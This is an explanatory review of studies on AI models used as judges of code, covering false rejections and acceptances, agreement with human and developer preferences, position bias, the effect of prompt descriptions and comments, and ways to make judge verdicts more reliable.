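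Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict. The models may have been too strict because the request for a fix led them to expect that something needed fixing. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that reasoning before a verdict makes a judge too strict, and its results need not conflict with the success of judges that reason first.

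The explanations were often unsupported. Jin and Chen classified the main complaint in 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48.2%), the complaint was that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example input that would make it fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13.2% on a nonexistent error at a boundary, such as the end of a range, and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

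Some of the rejections may have been fair, because a loosely worded task can have several valid readings and the benchmark's official solution follows only one. Such ambiguity could account for part of the high rejection rate on MBPP, but it can't by itself explain why the same model rejected more than twice as many of the same programs when the prompt changed.

Even when a model correctly rejected a faulty program, its diagnosis could be wrong. With the longest prompt, every model's description of the symptoms matched the known ones in more than 90% of cases, but its description of the type of bug matched in only 38–75%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. GPT-4o, itself an AI judge, assessed these matches. A wrong diagnosis doesn't affect a pass-or-fail label, but it can mislead anyone who uses the critique to repair the program.

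Jin and Chen then ran the original program and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix made no difference or did worse, they overturned the model's rejection. On MBPP, the average false rejection rate fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, while false acceptances rose slightly. This method is less useful for labelling than those figures suggest, because it relies partly on the tests that define the right answer. Where good tests exist, a company could run the original program on them without using an AI judge.

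### Excessive strictness about comments

AI judges can also be too strict about text that accompanies code. For *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,500 AI-written code comments in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Experts, including at least one native-level speaker of each language, rated each comment correct, partly correct or incorrect and labelled its errors from a list of 26 types. Eight AI judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, did the same.

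The judges assigned more error labels than the experts did, and often labelled a comment as lacking detail when the experts did not. The judges were better at spotting concrete faults, such as a web address or runnable code inside a comment. The experts usually agreed when a judge called a comment correct, but they often considered a comment at least partly correct when a judge called it incorrect.

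In English, the judges tended to give lower ratings than the experts. In the other languages, they were more likely to approve comments that the experts had rejected, even though they assigned too many individual error labels overall. Katzy and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences in rating more than small ones. Agreement was lowest in Chinese, where no judge reached 0.3, while the best judges in the other languages reached 0.6–0.8. A company that tested a judge only on English comments could therefore be wrong about both the size and the direction of its bias in other languages.

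These results concern code comments, and a judge might misread a comment in Chinese but still understand the program beside it. Some failures were also missing answers rather than bad judgements. With one prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 VL 235B returned empty answers for more than 80% of the Dutch cases.

### Accepting faulty programs

Other experiments found that AI judges were too lenient about code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models as judges of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, written by people or by the same eight models. The problems came from the CoderEval benchmark, excluding any with tests that a function that did nothing could pass. The judges saw the task description and the code, but no tests or reference solution. GPT-4-turbo, the best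 of the eight, still accepted half of the incorrect programs.

GPT-4o, by contrast, accepted no more than 11% of the faulty programs on any of Jin and Chen's three sets of tasks. Differences between the models may partly explain this, but so may differences between the bugs. Many of Jin and Chen's faulty programs were correct solutions with a small fault inserted, whereas Crupi and colleagues' wrong programs were mostly failed attempts by language models. A failed attempt can look coherent throughout and still solve the wrong problem, and a judge that labels training data has to catch such errors.

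More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, compared an AI judge's scores with those of three experienced annotators on 450 pieces of code. In 31 of 50 failures that its authors examined, the judge's score was too high. The judge's main weakness was code that looked plausible but contained a bug. In 12 cases, it rewarded unrequested code that the annotators marked down.

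AI judges therefore have no fixed tendency to be too strict or too lenient. A company might find that AI judges reject good programs under one prompt and accept faulty ones when the source of the code changes. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes, so tests should report false rejections and false acceptances separately.

### How closely judges follow human scores

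*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' scores with human scores, rather than with test results, on three tasks: translating code between programming languages, generating code from a description and summarising code in words. Two human evaluators scored each of 450 AI-written answers from one to five, based on both correctness and quality. The researchers calculated the correlation between the evaluators' average scores and each AI judge's scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relationship.

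| Task | Between the two evaluators | Best AI judge | Best text-matching measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Code generation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Code summarisation | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The best judges used GPT-4o for translation and summarisation, and DeepSeek-V2.5 for code generation. On that last task, the best judge was barely ahead of the text-matching measures, which compare an answer's wording with that of a reference solution. However, the judge had the advantage of not needing a reference solution.

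Wang and colleagues describe the results for translation and generation as near-human. That is somewhat generous, because the AI judges' scores were compared with the average of two people's scores, which is easier to match than one person's. If two human evaluators correlate with each other at r, a third who correlates equally well with each of them would correlate with their average at r√(2/(1 + r)). That gives 0.89 for translation and 0.84 for generation, so the best judges fell short by about 0.08 and 0.15. However, the human evaluators saw a reference solution and the AI judges didn't, which may explain some of the shortfall.

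A high correlation also does not prove that a judge can tell working code from broken code. A judge that added a point to every score would keep the same correlation but pass more faulty programs at any fixed pass mark. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to choose between two answers, the models often chose inconsistently after the answers swapped places.

Results conflict most for code summaries. Wang and colleagues' judges tracked human scores poorly, perhaps because the judges failed to mark down the many summaries that explained the code step by step instead of stating its purpose. Crupi and colleagues found moderate agreement between GPT-4-turbo and people on a different set of 1,163 summaries. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that judges' decisions are sensitive to the model, the task and the prompt.

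The human scores vary in quality too. Crupi and colleagues first planned to use an existing set of ratings by 226 developers, but they agreed only weakly on whether a summary covered the code's content. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was about 0.2, so even an excellent judge would have looked unreliable against their ratings. The researchers instead recruited nine new raters, gave them detailed guidelines and obtained alphas of 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python.

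## Do AI judges prefer the code that developers prefer?

Even when code passes every test, two competent developers may disagree about how many comments a function needs, or whether to split it into three smaller ones. Tests cannot settle such choices, so researchers have to ask developers what they prefer. CodePrefBench included 145 such pairs, and two studies from 2026 covered many more. One compared AI judges with choices that developers had made in their own work, and the other with ratings by hired experts. The judges, all released by the end of 2025, often disagreed with the developers. But the developers also disagreed with one another, which limits how often any judge could agree with them.

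### Choices from everyday programming

For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the code editor VS Code that suggests two ways to complete a developer's code, each from a different model. The developer presses Tab to insert the upper suggestion or Shift+Tab for the lower one, and each insertion counts as a vote. Developers can also ignore both. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The users received free access to the models instead of payment.

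This work had little in common with contest problems, since only 18% of it involved designing algorithms. The kind of task also affected which models users preferred. The results of 31% of the possible comparisons between models differed substantially between website or server code and algorithm problems, but only about 7% did between Python and other languages.

For *EDIT-Bench*, an overlapping team (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar extension to collect instructed edits, in which a developer highlights some code and describes the change they want. They gathered 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users. The instructions were often terse. One user wrote "do not use R style, use python style", and others pasted in an error message.

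Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, took about 500 choices from each collection. They added 500 choices involving requests to write or change code from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare two chatbots' answers. They used their method, TRACE, to measure how often a judge picks the answer the user picked, then look for the criteria behind the disagreements.

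They tested thirteen judges: seven general-purpose models (such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1), four language models trained specifically for judging, and two small reward models. The language models read the user's code or question and both answers, but had no other information about the user or the project. For completions and chat, the prompts also asked them to consider factors such as relevance, accuracy and style.

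### How often the judges picked the user's choice

Each language model judged every pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. On pairs where a judge picked the same answer both times, the best judge agreed with the user 68.1% of the time for completions, 67.4% for chat and 56.1% for edits. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as 6 to 18 percentage points above chance.

Those figures leave out every pair on which the judge changed its verdict. The researchers also report an overall accuracy, which was below 50% for all thirteen judges on edits and for most of them on completions. The figures fit a rule that gives a judge credit only if it picks the user's choice in both orders. Under that rule, a judge that picked at random each time would score 25%, rather than 50%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero.

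Under this rule, overall accuracy equals the share of stable verdicts multiplied by the accuracy of those verdicts. Atla Selene 1, a 70-billion-parameter model trained for judging, had the best score for chat at 67.4%, but its overall accuracy was only 24.4%. Its verdicts must therefore have been stable on about 36% of the pairs.

A judge that changes its verdict after a swap is right in only one of the two orders, so it's fairer to give it half credit. This is the same as averaging its accuracy over both orders, as Jiang and colleagues did for CodeJudgeBench. Claude Sonnet 4 was right in both orders on 55.6% of the completions and changed its verdict on about 18%, so its average is about 65%. The third column of the table shows these averages, assuming that the judges always gave a valid answer.

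| Setting | Best judge, stable verdicts only | Best judge, average of both orders | Majority of human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | about 65% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 83.3% |
| Chat | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1) | about 64% (GPT-5 mini) | 70.0% |
| Instructed edits | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | about 54% (Skywork Critic) | 66.7% |

The paper gives two conflicting results for GPT-5 mini in chat, but the conflict makes little difference here because the next-best judge, o3-mini, averages about 63%.

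The human figures are the share of pairs on which a majority of annotators picked the same answer as the original user. Each setting had only 30 pairs, and the majority matched the user on 25 completions, 21 chat answers and 20 edits. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 66–93% for completions, 52–83% for chat and 49–81% for edits. Only the interval for completions lies entirely above the best judge's average, and the margin is small.

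Mittal and colleagues report that annotators beat the best judge by 22.5 points for completions, 12.4 for chat and 15.9 for edits. The figure for edits doesn't match their own table, where the best overall accuracy is 47.0%, which makes the lead 19.7 points. All three leads are also too large, because the strict rule lowers the scores of judges that change their verdicts but not those of the annotators. Using the averages above, the leads are about 19 points for completions, 6 for chat and 13 for edits.

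High scores on general tests of AI judges did not guarantee high scores here. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench but barely beat chance on edits. Some specialised judges were also given incomplete files. Atla Selene 1 has a limit of 4,096 tokens, and its overall accuracy on completions was 47.3% when the whole prompt fitted and 18.2% when the researchers had to cut it.

Edits may have been hardest because users left so much of what they wanted unstated. Chi and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they turned the collected edits into a benchmark with tests. They told their programmers to drop any problem whose intention was still unclear from the instruction, the file, the highlighted code and the cursor position. They could build tests for only 109 of about 470 candidates, though ambiguity was not the only reason. The human annotators in TRACE also had to guess what the user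 meant, and they did worse on edits than on completions.

### What users and judges weighted differently

To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues drew up ten criteria for each setting, such as conciseness and error handling. Some came from GPT-4o, which described how the answers differed in small batches of pairs and then proposed criteria. Others came from three engineers, who chose between the answers in 30 pairs per setting and explained their choices. GPT-5.1 then recorded which answer, if either, did better on each criterion in every pair.

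The researchers used these records to predict choices by logistic regression, the method behind the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀)

Each s is 1 if A did better on that criterion, −1 if B did better and 0 if they were equal. Each β is a criterion's weight, and the larger it is, the more an advantage on that criterion raises an answer's chance of winning. The researchers fitted one set of weights to the users' choices and another to each judge's. For completions, GPT-5's weight on whether the code does what it is supposed to do was 0.57 higher than the users' weight. Doing better on that criterion therefore multiplied an answer's odds of winning by a factor about 1.8 times (e^0.57) as large with GPT-5 as with users.

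When the researchers pooled the judges' results, they found significant gaps between the weights that judges and users gave to eight criteria. For completions, the judges gave more weight to function and less to clarity than users did. In chat, they gave more weight to explanations of the code and less to detail specific to the user's problem. For edits, they again tended to undervalue clarity, although Skywork Critic gave it more weight than users did.

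The differences between suggestions could be small. In one case, the user was writing a function that takes a list of daily share prices and counts, for each day, how many consecutive days up to and including that day had a price no higher than that day's. One suggestion handled every day in the same loop. The other wrote out the first day's answer, which is always one, and started the loop on the second day. GPT-5.1 rated the first suggestion better on function and the second better on clarity. Five of the eight judges with stable verdicts picked the first suggestion, but the user picked the second.

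The evidence that judges and users disagree is stronger than the evidence about which criteria they weigh differently. The study compared thirteen judges' weights with the users' weights on ten criteria in each of three settings. Of these 390 comparisons, 35 were significant at the 95% level, but about 20 would be expected by chance even if no real differences existed. The comparisons also rely on the same users' choices, so if the users' weight on clarity came out too high by chance, every judge would appear to undervalue clarity. In addition, GPT-5.1 decided what counted as clear, and a developer might disagree.

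A gap also doesn't prove that the judge made the worse choice. A judge that puts more weight on function than users do may be overlooking what makes code pleasant to work with, or it may be detecting faults that users missed. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors missed planted bugs after nearly an hour with a program, so users who choose in a few seconds must miss some too. Running both answers against tests would help separate these explanations, but TRACE has no test results.

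### Can a single click be trusted?

Copilot Arena gives good reason to doubt individual votes. Users took a median of seven seconds to choose and picked the upper suggestion 86% of the time, although the extension placed the two models' suggestions in random order. Suppose that some users always take the upper suggestion and the rest choose only on merit. Because the order was random, the second group would pick the lower suggestion half the time. The lower suggestion got 14% of all votes, so the second group would have cast 28% of them. The other 72% would be no evidence of which suggestion was better.

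Chi and colleagues argue that the habit of accepting the upper suggestion was not a reflex, because users took a median of six seconds to accept the upper suggestion and nine to accept the lower one. But users could still have spent those six seconds reading only the upper suggestion and decided it was good enough. Random placement gives every model the same help, so this matters much less for ranking models than when each click is used as the right answer for a judge.

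For this reason, TRACE includes a completion only if the user picked the lower suggestion. This removes the most doubtful votes, but it may also favour pairs in which the lower suggestion was clearly better. Human annotators would find such pairs easier to judge, which could be why they agreed with users more often on completions than in the other settings.

The remaining noise still limits how well a judge can score, because even a perfect judge would disagree with clicks that were slips. Slips would lower human annotators' scores too. As long as the slips are random, nobody can match the clicks more often than the clicks match the users' considered preferences. The annotators' 83.3% on completions therefore suggests that at least about 83% of those clicks reflected considered preferences. The best judge scored well below that, at 65%, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall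 on completions. With 30 pairs each, the results for chat and edits are too imprecise for the same argument.

Chi and colleagues also used the votes to rank models. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding, but no more than 0.1 with most benchmarks that use fixed tests. These correlations are rough because each comparison included at most ten models, but they suggest that users in different settings value some of the same things, and that test results don't capture them.

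Even a careful user can choose badly if the code's behaviour is hard to predict from its text. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore let users run and try out both models' programs before voting. In one example, two models each wrote a photo gallery web page. Both programs looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a working grid of pictures. The researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations and kept 4,731 votes from those with at least two exchanges and some executed code.

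Most of the AI judges tested agreed with these votes more often when they received the results of running the programs, such as screenshots. Part of the disagreement between judges and users can therefore come from judges not knowing what the code does. The judges in TRACE saw only text, so some of the apparent difference in taste might disappear if they could see the programs run.

### Style without a right answer

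A study from the Technical University of Darmstadt removed most of the doubt about correctness. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs in which both were meant to solve the same problem. Each pair differed mainly in one of four ways:

- **Commenting:** the share of lines that are comments.
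- **Modularity:** the number of separate functions and modules relative to the length of the program.
- **Complexity:** how fast the running time and memory use grow with the size of the input.
- **Readability:** a combined score based on features such as line length and the number of loops.

For commenting and modularity, the researchers had a language model write contrasting versions of existing programs, which they reviewed by hand. People wrote both programs in the other pairs. Complexity is arguably less a matter of taste than the rest, since a much slower program can be useless on large inputs.

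The researchers hired 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds. Each had first passed a test of whether they could tell, for example, which of two programs had more comments. Three of them rated each pair of programs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. They also saw a label describing how the programs differed.

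Before comparing models with the experts, the researchers tested whether the models' choices matched their stated preferences. They gave thirteen models a problem and asked whether they preferred, say, minimal or extensive commenting. In a separate session, the models chose between two programs with those properties. The researchers then repeated the test with the options in reverse order. The table shows some of the results.

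| Model | Choice of code matched stated preference | Same choice after swapping the options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90% | 0% |

Qwen3 8B's 90% consistency is misleading because the model chose by position, tending to pick the same letter whether the options were descriptions or programs. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash contradicted their stated preference in most cases, more often than random choices would. Putting both questions in the same conversation didn't help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's consistency fell to 15%.

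These contradictions mean that asking the models what they value is a poor way to predict how they will label code. A contradiction isn't always a mistake, though, since a developer can favour extensive comments in principle and still reject a program whose comments repeat what every line does. The study also didn't measure how often people contradict their own stated preferences, because the experts' entry test checked only whether they could recognise the properties.

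### How far the experts disagreed

Two experts who rated the same pair differed by an average of 1.74 points on the six-point scale. The difference was largest for commenting, at 1.93, and smallest for readability, at 1.49. If two people picked ratings at random, with all six equally likely, they would differ by an average of 35/18, or about 1.94 points. By this rough baseline, the experts agreed only slightly more than they would by chance overall, and barely more than chance on commenting.

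An agreement coefficient such as kappa can measure how much a label depends on who gives it, which anyone who trains on the labels would need to know. Mokhova and colleagues deliberately didn't calculate one because they thought it would imply that a subjective question had a right answer, but it need not imply that.

They then had five models rate the same pairs. On average, Qwen3-Coder 30B's ratings were 1.25 points from the experts' mean, compared with 1.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.54 for Llama 3 70B, 1.85 for GPT-5 mini and 1.89 for DeepSeek-GRM 16B, a model built for judging. These figures aren't directly comparable with the experts' 1.74, because they measure the distance from an average of three people, whereas the experts' figure measures the distance between individuals. An average is easier to get close to because individual differences partly cancel out.

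If the experts' ratings of each pair scatter independently around a common value, a fourth expert's rating would typically be about 1.4 points from the mean of the other three. This is about √(2/3), or 82%, of the typical distance between two experts. By this rough estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost as close to the experts' mean as another expert would have been, Qwen3-Coder was closer, and GPT-5 mini was clearly further away.

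However, a model could stay fairly close to most of the experts' average ratings without understanding each case, by always giving a cautious rating near the middle. Llama 3 70B used the scale very differently from the experts, and the researchers suspect that it came close to their ratings only because its ratings consistently leaned in a direction that happened to suit this comparison. GPT-5 mini's ratings, by contrast, had nearly the same overall distribution as the experts', but it often gave them to the wrong pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts', the highest of any model, so it followed their preferences to some extent.

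The researchers also examined 20 complexity pairs on which GPT-5 mini and at least one expert disagreed, and criticised the model's reasoning. In one case, it strongly preferred bubble sort, a simple way to sort a list, to merge sort, which is much faster on long lists. But two of the three experts also leaned towards bubble sort. In all five disagreements that the paper sets out in full, GPT-5 mini favoured the same program as at least two of the experts, and mostly just gave a more extreme rating. A preference label that records only the winner would have matched the majority in all five. These examples can't show how common this was, but they do show that a model and an expert can give very different ratings and still agree about which program is better.

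### Whose preference should a label record?

One pair in the Darmstadt study was two versions of a Fibonacci function, one with a few comments and one with a comment at almost every step. One expert gave the heavily commented version the strongest possible preference, a 5, and the other two gave ratings of 1. The average of 2.33 indicates a slight preference for fewer comments, which none of the three held. Ratings of 2, 2 and 3 would produce the same average and the same two-to-one vote, even though those experts would have only weak preferences.

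Training on such votes amplifies the majority's preference. If two-thirds of developers prefer fewer comments, the Bradley-Terry fit scores the sparse version about 0.7 points higher (the natural logarithm of 2). A model trained to maximise that score may learn to write sparse comments every time, so a third of its users would consistently get the style they like less. Collecting more labels would not fix this, because the split would still be two to one.

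The same split limits any judge that knows nothing about the individual user. If two-thirds of developers prefer one answer, the judge can do no better than pick that answer and disagree with the other third. Its highest possible agreement over many pairs is therefore the average size of the majority. This limit, rather than any fault in the judges, could explain part of the low agreement in TRACE. On completions, though, the judges still did worse than the human annotators, who didn't know the user either.

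It is therefore better to decide whose preference matters before collecting labels. For a coding assistant that one person uses, it makes sense to record that person's choices separately from everyone else's. For code that a team will share, the relevant preference may be that of the people who maintain it, who may not be the people who gave the labels. The 25 software engineers whom Mokhova and colleagues surveyed agreed that the requirements of a project or company influence all four properties. Without that context, two experts can give opposite labels that are each right for their own work.

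An AI judge could receive a project's style guide or examples of a developer's earlier choices along with the code. Neither TRACE nor the Darmstadt study provided these, so their results show how well the models predicted preferences without information about the developers who held them. Human annotators face the same limitation, and hiring more of them would measure the majority preference more precisely but wouldn't show what a particular developer wants.

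## What makes an AI judge's verdict on code more or less reliable?

A project's style guide should change a judge's verdict, because it affects which program is better for that project. Verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the code, such as which program the prompt shows first. *Bias in the Loop* measured several of these influences on CodeJudgeBench, which pairs correct programs, bug fixes and test cases with incorrect ones.

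The researchers used two small open-weight judges, the general model Qwen3-4B and the code-specialised model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They also report results for an unspecified version of GPT, but those results have a serious problem, described below. They prompted the judge to solve the problem itself, compare both answers with its own solution and pick one, with no ties allowed.

In eleven further versions of the prompt, the researchers added a sentence about each answer without changing the code. One version called the first answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second the original draft. They ran every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. The description they were testing always went with the first answer, so it applied to the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other.

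### Which answer comes first

Even without any descriptions, both judges' verdicts depended on the order of the options, but in opposite directions. When choosing between programs, Qwen3-4B picked the right one 75.4% of the time when it came second and 67.5% when it came first. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did better when the right program came first (61.0%) than when it came second (44.3%, which is worse than guessing). For test cases, the gaps grew to 13 and 24 percentage points, respectively. Larger judges can have the same weakness, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the TRACE study.

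The harm from position bias depends on how a developer orders the answers. In random order, the bias acts like random error, but if a company always shows its new model's answers first, it skews the results in one direction. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the first program in about 58% of all comparisons, so a new model no better than the old one would appear to win about 58% of the time if its answers always came first.

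### A sentence about the program

The table shows how often each judge picked the first program when that program was right and when it was wrong. A perfect judge would pick it 100% of the time in the "right" columns and 0% of the time in the "wrong" ones.

| Description of the first program | Qwen3-4B, right | Qwen3-4B, wrong | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
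| None | 67.5% | 24.6% | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 33.2% | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% | 34.5% | 86.9% | 83.2% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 28.3% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| In a style 90% of developers preferred | 61.3% | 24.0% | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| From the judge's own model family | 67.4% | 26.1% | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6% | 19.8% | 30.4% | 27.9% |

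Most descriptions made a judge either more or less likely to pick the first program, whether that program was right or wrong. When the prompt described the first program as having a confident tone, Qwen3-4B picked it about 9 points more often in both cases, and its average accuracy over both orders stayed between 71% and 72%. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the first program more than nine times in ten whether it was right or wrong, so its verdict was almost no evidence of which program was right. If an experiment had always put the right program first, this description would have appeared to raise accuracy by 9 points for Qwen3-4B and 32 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

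Both judges shifted towards the program that the prompt called concise and away from the one it called extended, even though researchers often suspect AI judges of favouring long answers. The programs' lengths had not changed, so the judges were reacting to a claim about length. Real differences in length might have a different effect.

Some of the descriptions would also influence a careful person. If one program really is a corrected version of the other, a reviewer who is told so has a reason to favour it. A confident tone is much weaker evidence that a program works, yet it influenced Qwen2.5-Coder-3B most. The study included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether developers would resist these cues better.

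The descriptions mattered most on pairs that are hard for AI judges. Calling the first bug fix a refined revision raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on hard pairs from 43% to 62% when that fix was right, and lowered it from 55% to 37% when the fix was wrong. On easy pairs, it changed accuracy by only two or three percentage points. An average over all pairs would therefore understate the risk for a company that mostly needs labels for hard ones.

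In one medium-difficulty pair, both programs looked for the smallest total change that would make every number in a list equal to the same palindrome. The first program checked only the thousand palindromes closest to the median, and the second checked them all. Qwen3-4B wrongly picked the second, on the grounds that the first might miss the best answer. When the researchers added to the prompt that the first answer came with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B picked the first and gave the second program's slowness as the deciding factor. Both explanations sound plausible, so reading them would not reveal what had changed the verdict. But the change could be chance, because Qwen3-4B gave different verdicts on 23% of medium-difficulty program pairs when the researchers ran the same prompt twice.

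### Consistent verdicts and missing ones

Running a prompt twice is a useful check, but a judge can give the same verdict both times without basing it on the code. Without descriptions, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdict on 58.6% of program pairs. With the sentence about a confident tone, it did so on 86.1%. A judge that picked the first program at random 92% of the time would repeat its verdict on about 85% of pairs (0.92² + 0.08²), so nearly all of the extra consistency came from picking the first program almost every time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, fell from about 0.15 to about 0.05.

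Qwen3-4B's figures also leave out the cases in which it never gave a valid verdict. These made up more than half of the total, often because the model kept writing until it reached its output limit. If each missing verdict on programs counted as a coin toss, its accuracy without descriptions would drop from about 71% to about 60%. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was less accurate but gave a valid verdict 99% of the time.

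The GPT results would be the most useful for assessing larger commercial models, but they are weak evidence. *Bias in the Loop* reports them only for pairs with the right answer first, where a higher score may simply mean that the judge picked the first answer more often. A more serious problem is that all twelve of GPT's overall scores on programs, one for each version of the prompt, are exactly 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's. The difference is always 8.50 points on bug fixes and 19.03 on test cases. Separate measurements of two models would almost never differ by the same amount every time. Unless someone can explain the pattern or repeat the test, the study is evidence about only two small models.

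### Comments and authorship

Comments in code can make an AI judge less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested their effect on CodePrefBench with two of their CodeFavor judges, versions of Mistral models with 7 billion and 12 billion parameters that they had trained to compare programs without comments. When they left the comments in, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for the larger judge and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the smaller one. Accuracy on efficiency and security changed by less than two percentage points.

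Liu and colleagues suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing. However, only the faulty programs in these pairs were AI-written, so comments may have helped the AI judges recognise them as AI-written and prefer them for that reason. The judges also had not been trained on programs with comments. When they were, the larger judge's accuracy on correctness fell to 52.1%, barely above chance, while the smaller one's rose slightly to 60.5%. Removing comments before judging is easy and makes sense for assessing whether code works, but not whether it is easy to read.

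Authorship can also affect labels when AI models create a judge's training pairs. In one CodeFavor method, a draft model writes a program and a critic model reviews it. If the critic approves the draft, the researchers discard it. Otherwise the critic rewrites it, and the two versions become a training pair with the rewrite labelled as preferred. Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of Llama 3 models and trained a 12-billion-parameter judge on the pairs from each.

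| Draft model | Critic model | Drafts approved | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 17.9% | 59.8% | 70.5% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 27.2% | 58.9% | 58.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 21.6% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 89.4% |

When the same model wrote and critiqued the drafts, it approved more of them, and the judge trained on its pairs was less accurate on average. Liu and colleagues link the higher approval rates to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers. But the 8B critic may have approved more drafts because it was worse at finding faults, and the 70B model's drafts may have deserved more approval. The judge's accuracy on correctness also hardly changed, and most of the loss was in security and, with the 8B critic, efficiency.

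A cleaner test of self-preference keeps the programs the same and changes only their claimed author. *Bias in the Loop* did this by adding a sentence that attributed the first program to the judge's own model family, which changed how often either judge picked that program by less than three percentage points. A judge could still prefer its own style without being told who wrote the code. Using a judge from a different family is a sensible precaution, although Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges from different companies often make the same mistakes.

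### Judging one pair in both orders

Judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts depend on position. *Bias in the Loop* examines one easy and one hard pair in detail, recording the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B assigned to its choice when it named the winner.

For the hard pair, the researchers described whichever program came first as confident in tone, and the judge preferred that program in both orders. It gave the correct program a probability of 70.7% when that program came first, and the wrong program 85.2% when the order was reversed.

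A developer who ran only one order would record a clear preference for R or for W, depending on which came first. With both verdicts, the developer can drop the pair, record a tie or average the probabilities. Averaging gives R about 43% and W about 57%, a lead of only about 0.3 points for W in the Bradley-Terry formula. The average still favours the wrong option, but the developer no longer records a clear preference that depends on position.

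The same pair also shows that swapping the order can't detect an error the judge makes in both orders. Without the descriptions, the judge gave R a probability of 1.2% when R came first, and gave W 56.2% when R came second. It picked W both times, so a check for flips would have accepted the wrong label as reliable.

Swapping the order of the programs doesn't remove a preference for something in the programs themselves either. If a judge prefers programs with many comments, it will favour the same program in both orders. In the experiment, averaging over both orders cancelled most of the descriptions' effect on Qwen3-4B's accuracy because the descriptions always stayed with the first position. In a real set of answers, a misleading comment would move with its program, so averaging wouldn't cancel its effect.

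Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 70 of 100 pairs, is right on 60 of those, and flips on the other 30. A single random order would produce about 75 right labels. Running both orders and dropping the flips leaves 60 right and 10 wrong, which raises accuracy from 75% to 86%. But the 30 dropped pairs are probably among the hardest, so a reward model trained on the rest would learn less about such pairs. A developer should therefore report how many pairs were dropped as well as the accuracy on those that remain.

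*Bias in the Loop* recommends looking for better evidence when an AI judge's verdict flips, first by compiling the code, running tests or using a static analyser, and then through human review if those aren't possible. The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the AI judge's, to avoid being swayed by it.

### Asking about one property

Judges are also more accurate when the prompt defines what "better" means. The CodeFavor judges normally received a criterion, such as security, with each pair. When Liu and colleagues left it blank, accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for the larger judge and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the smaller one. Accuracy on efficiency fell by 4 and 9 points, respectively. On correctness, the larger judge did slightly better without a criterion, perhaps because it compared correctness by default, while the smaller one lost 4.5 points.

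A general criterion that didn't name the property avoided most of the loss, keeping average accuracy within two points of the usual prompt. Part of the loss may therefore have come from leaving blank a field that these judges had been trained to expect. A judge without that training might depend less on having a criterion and more on how precise it is.

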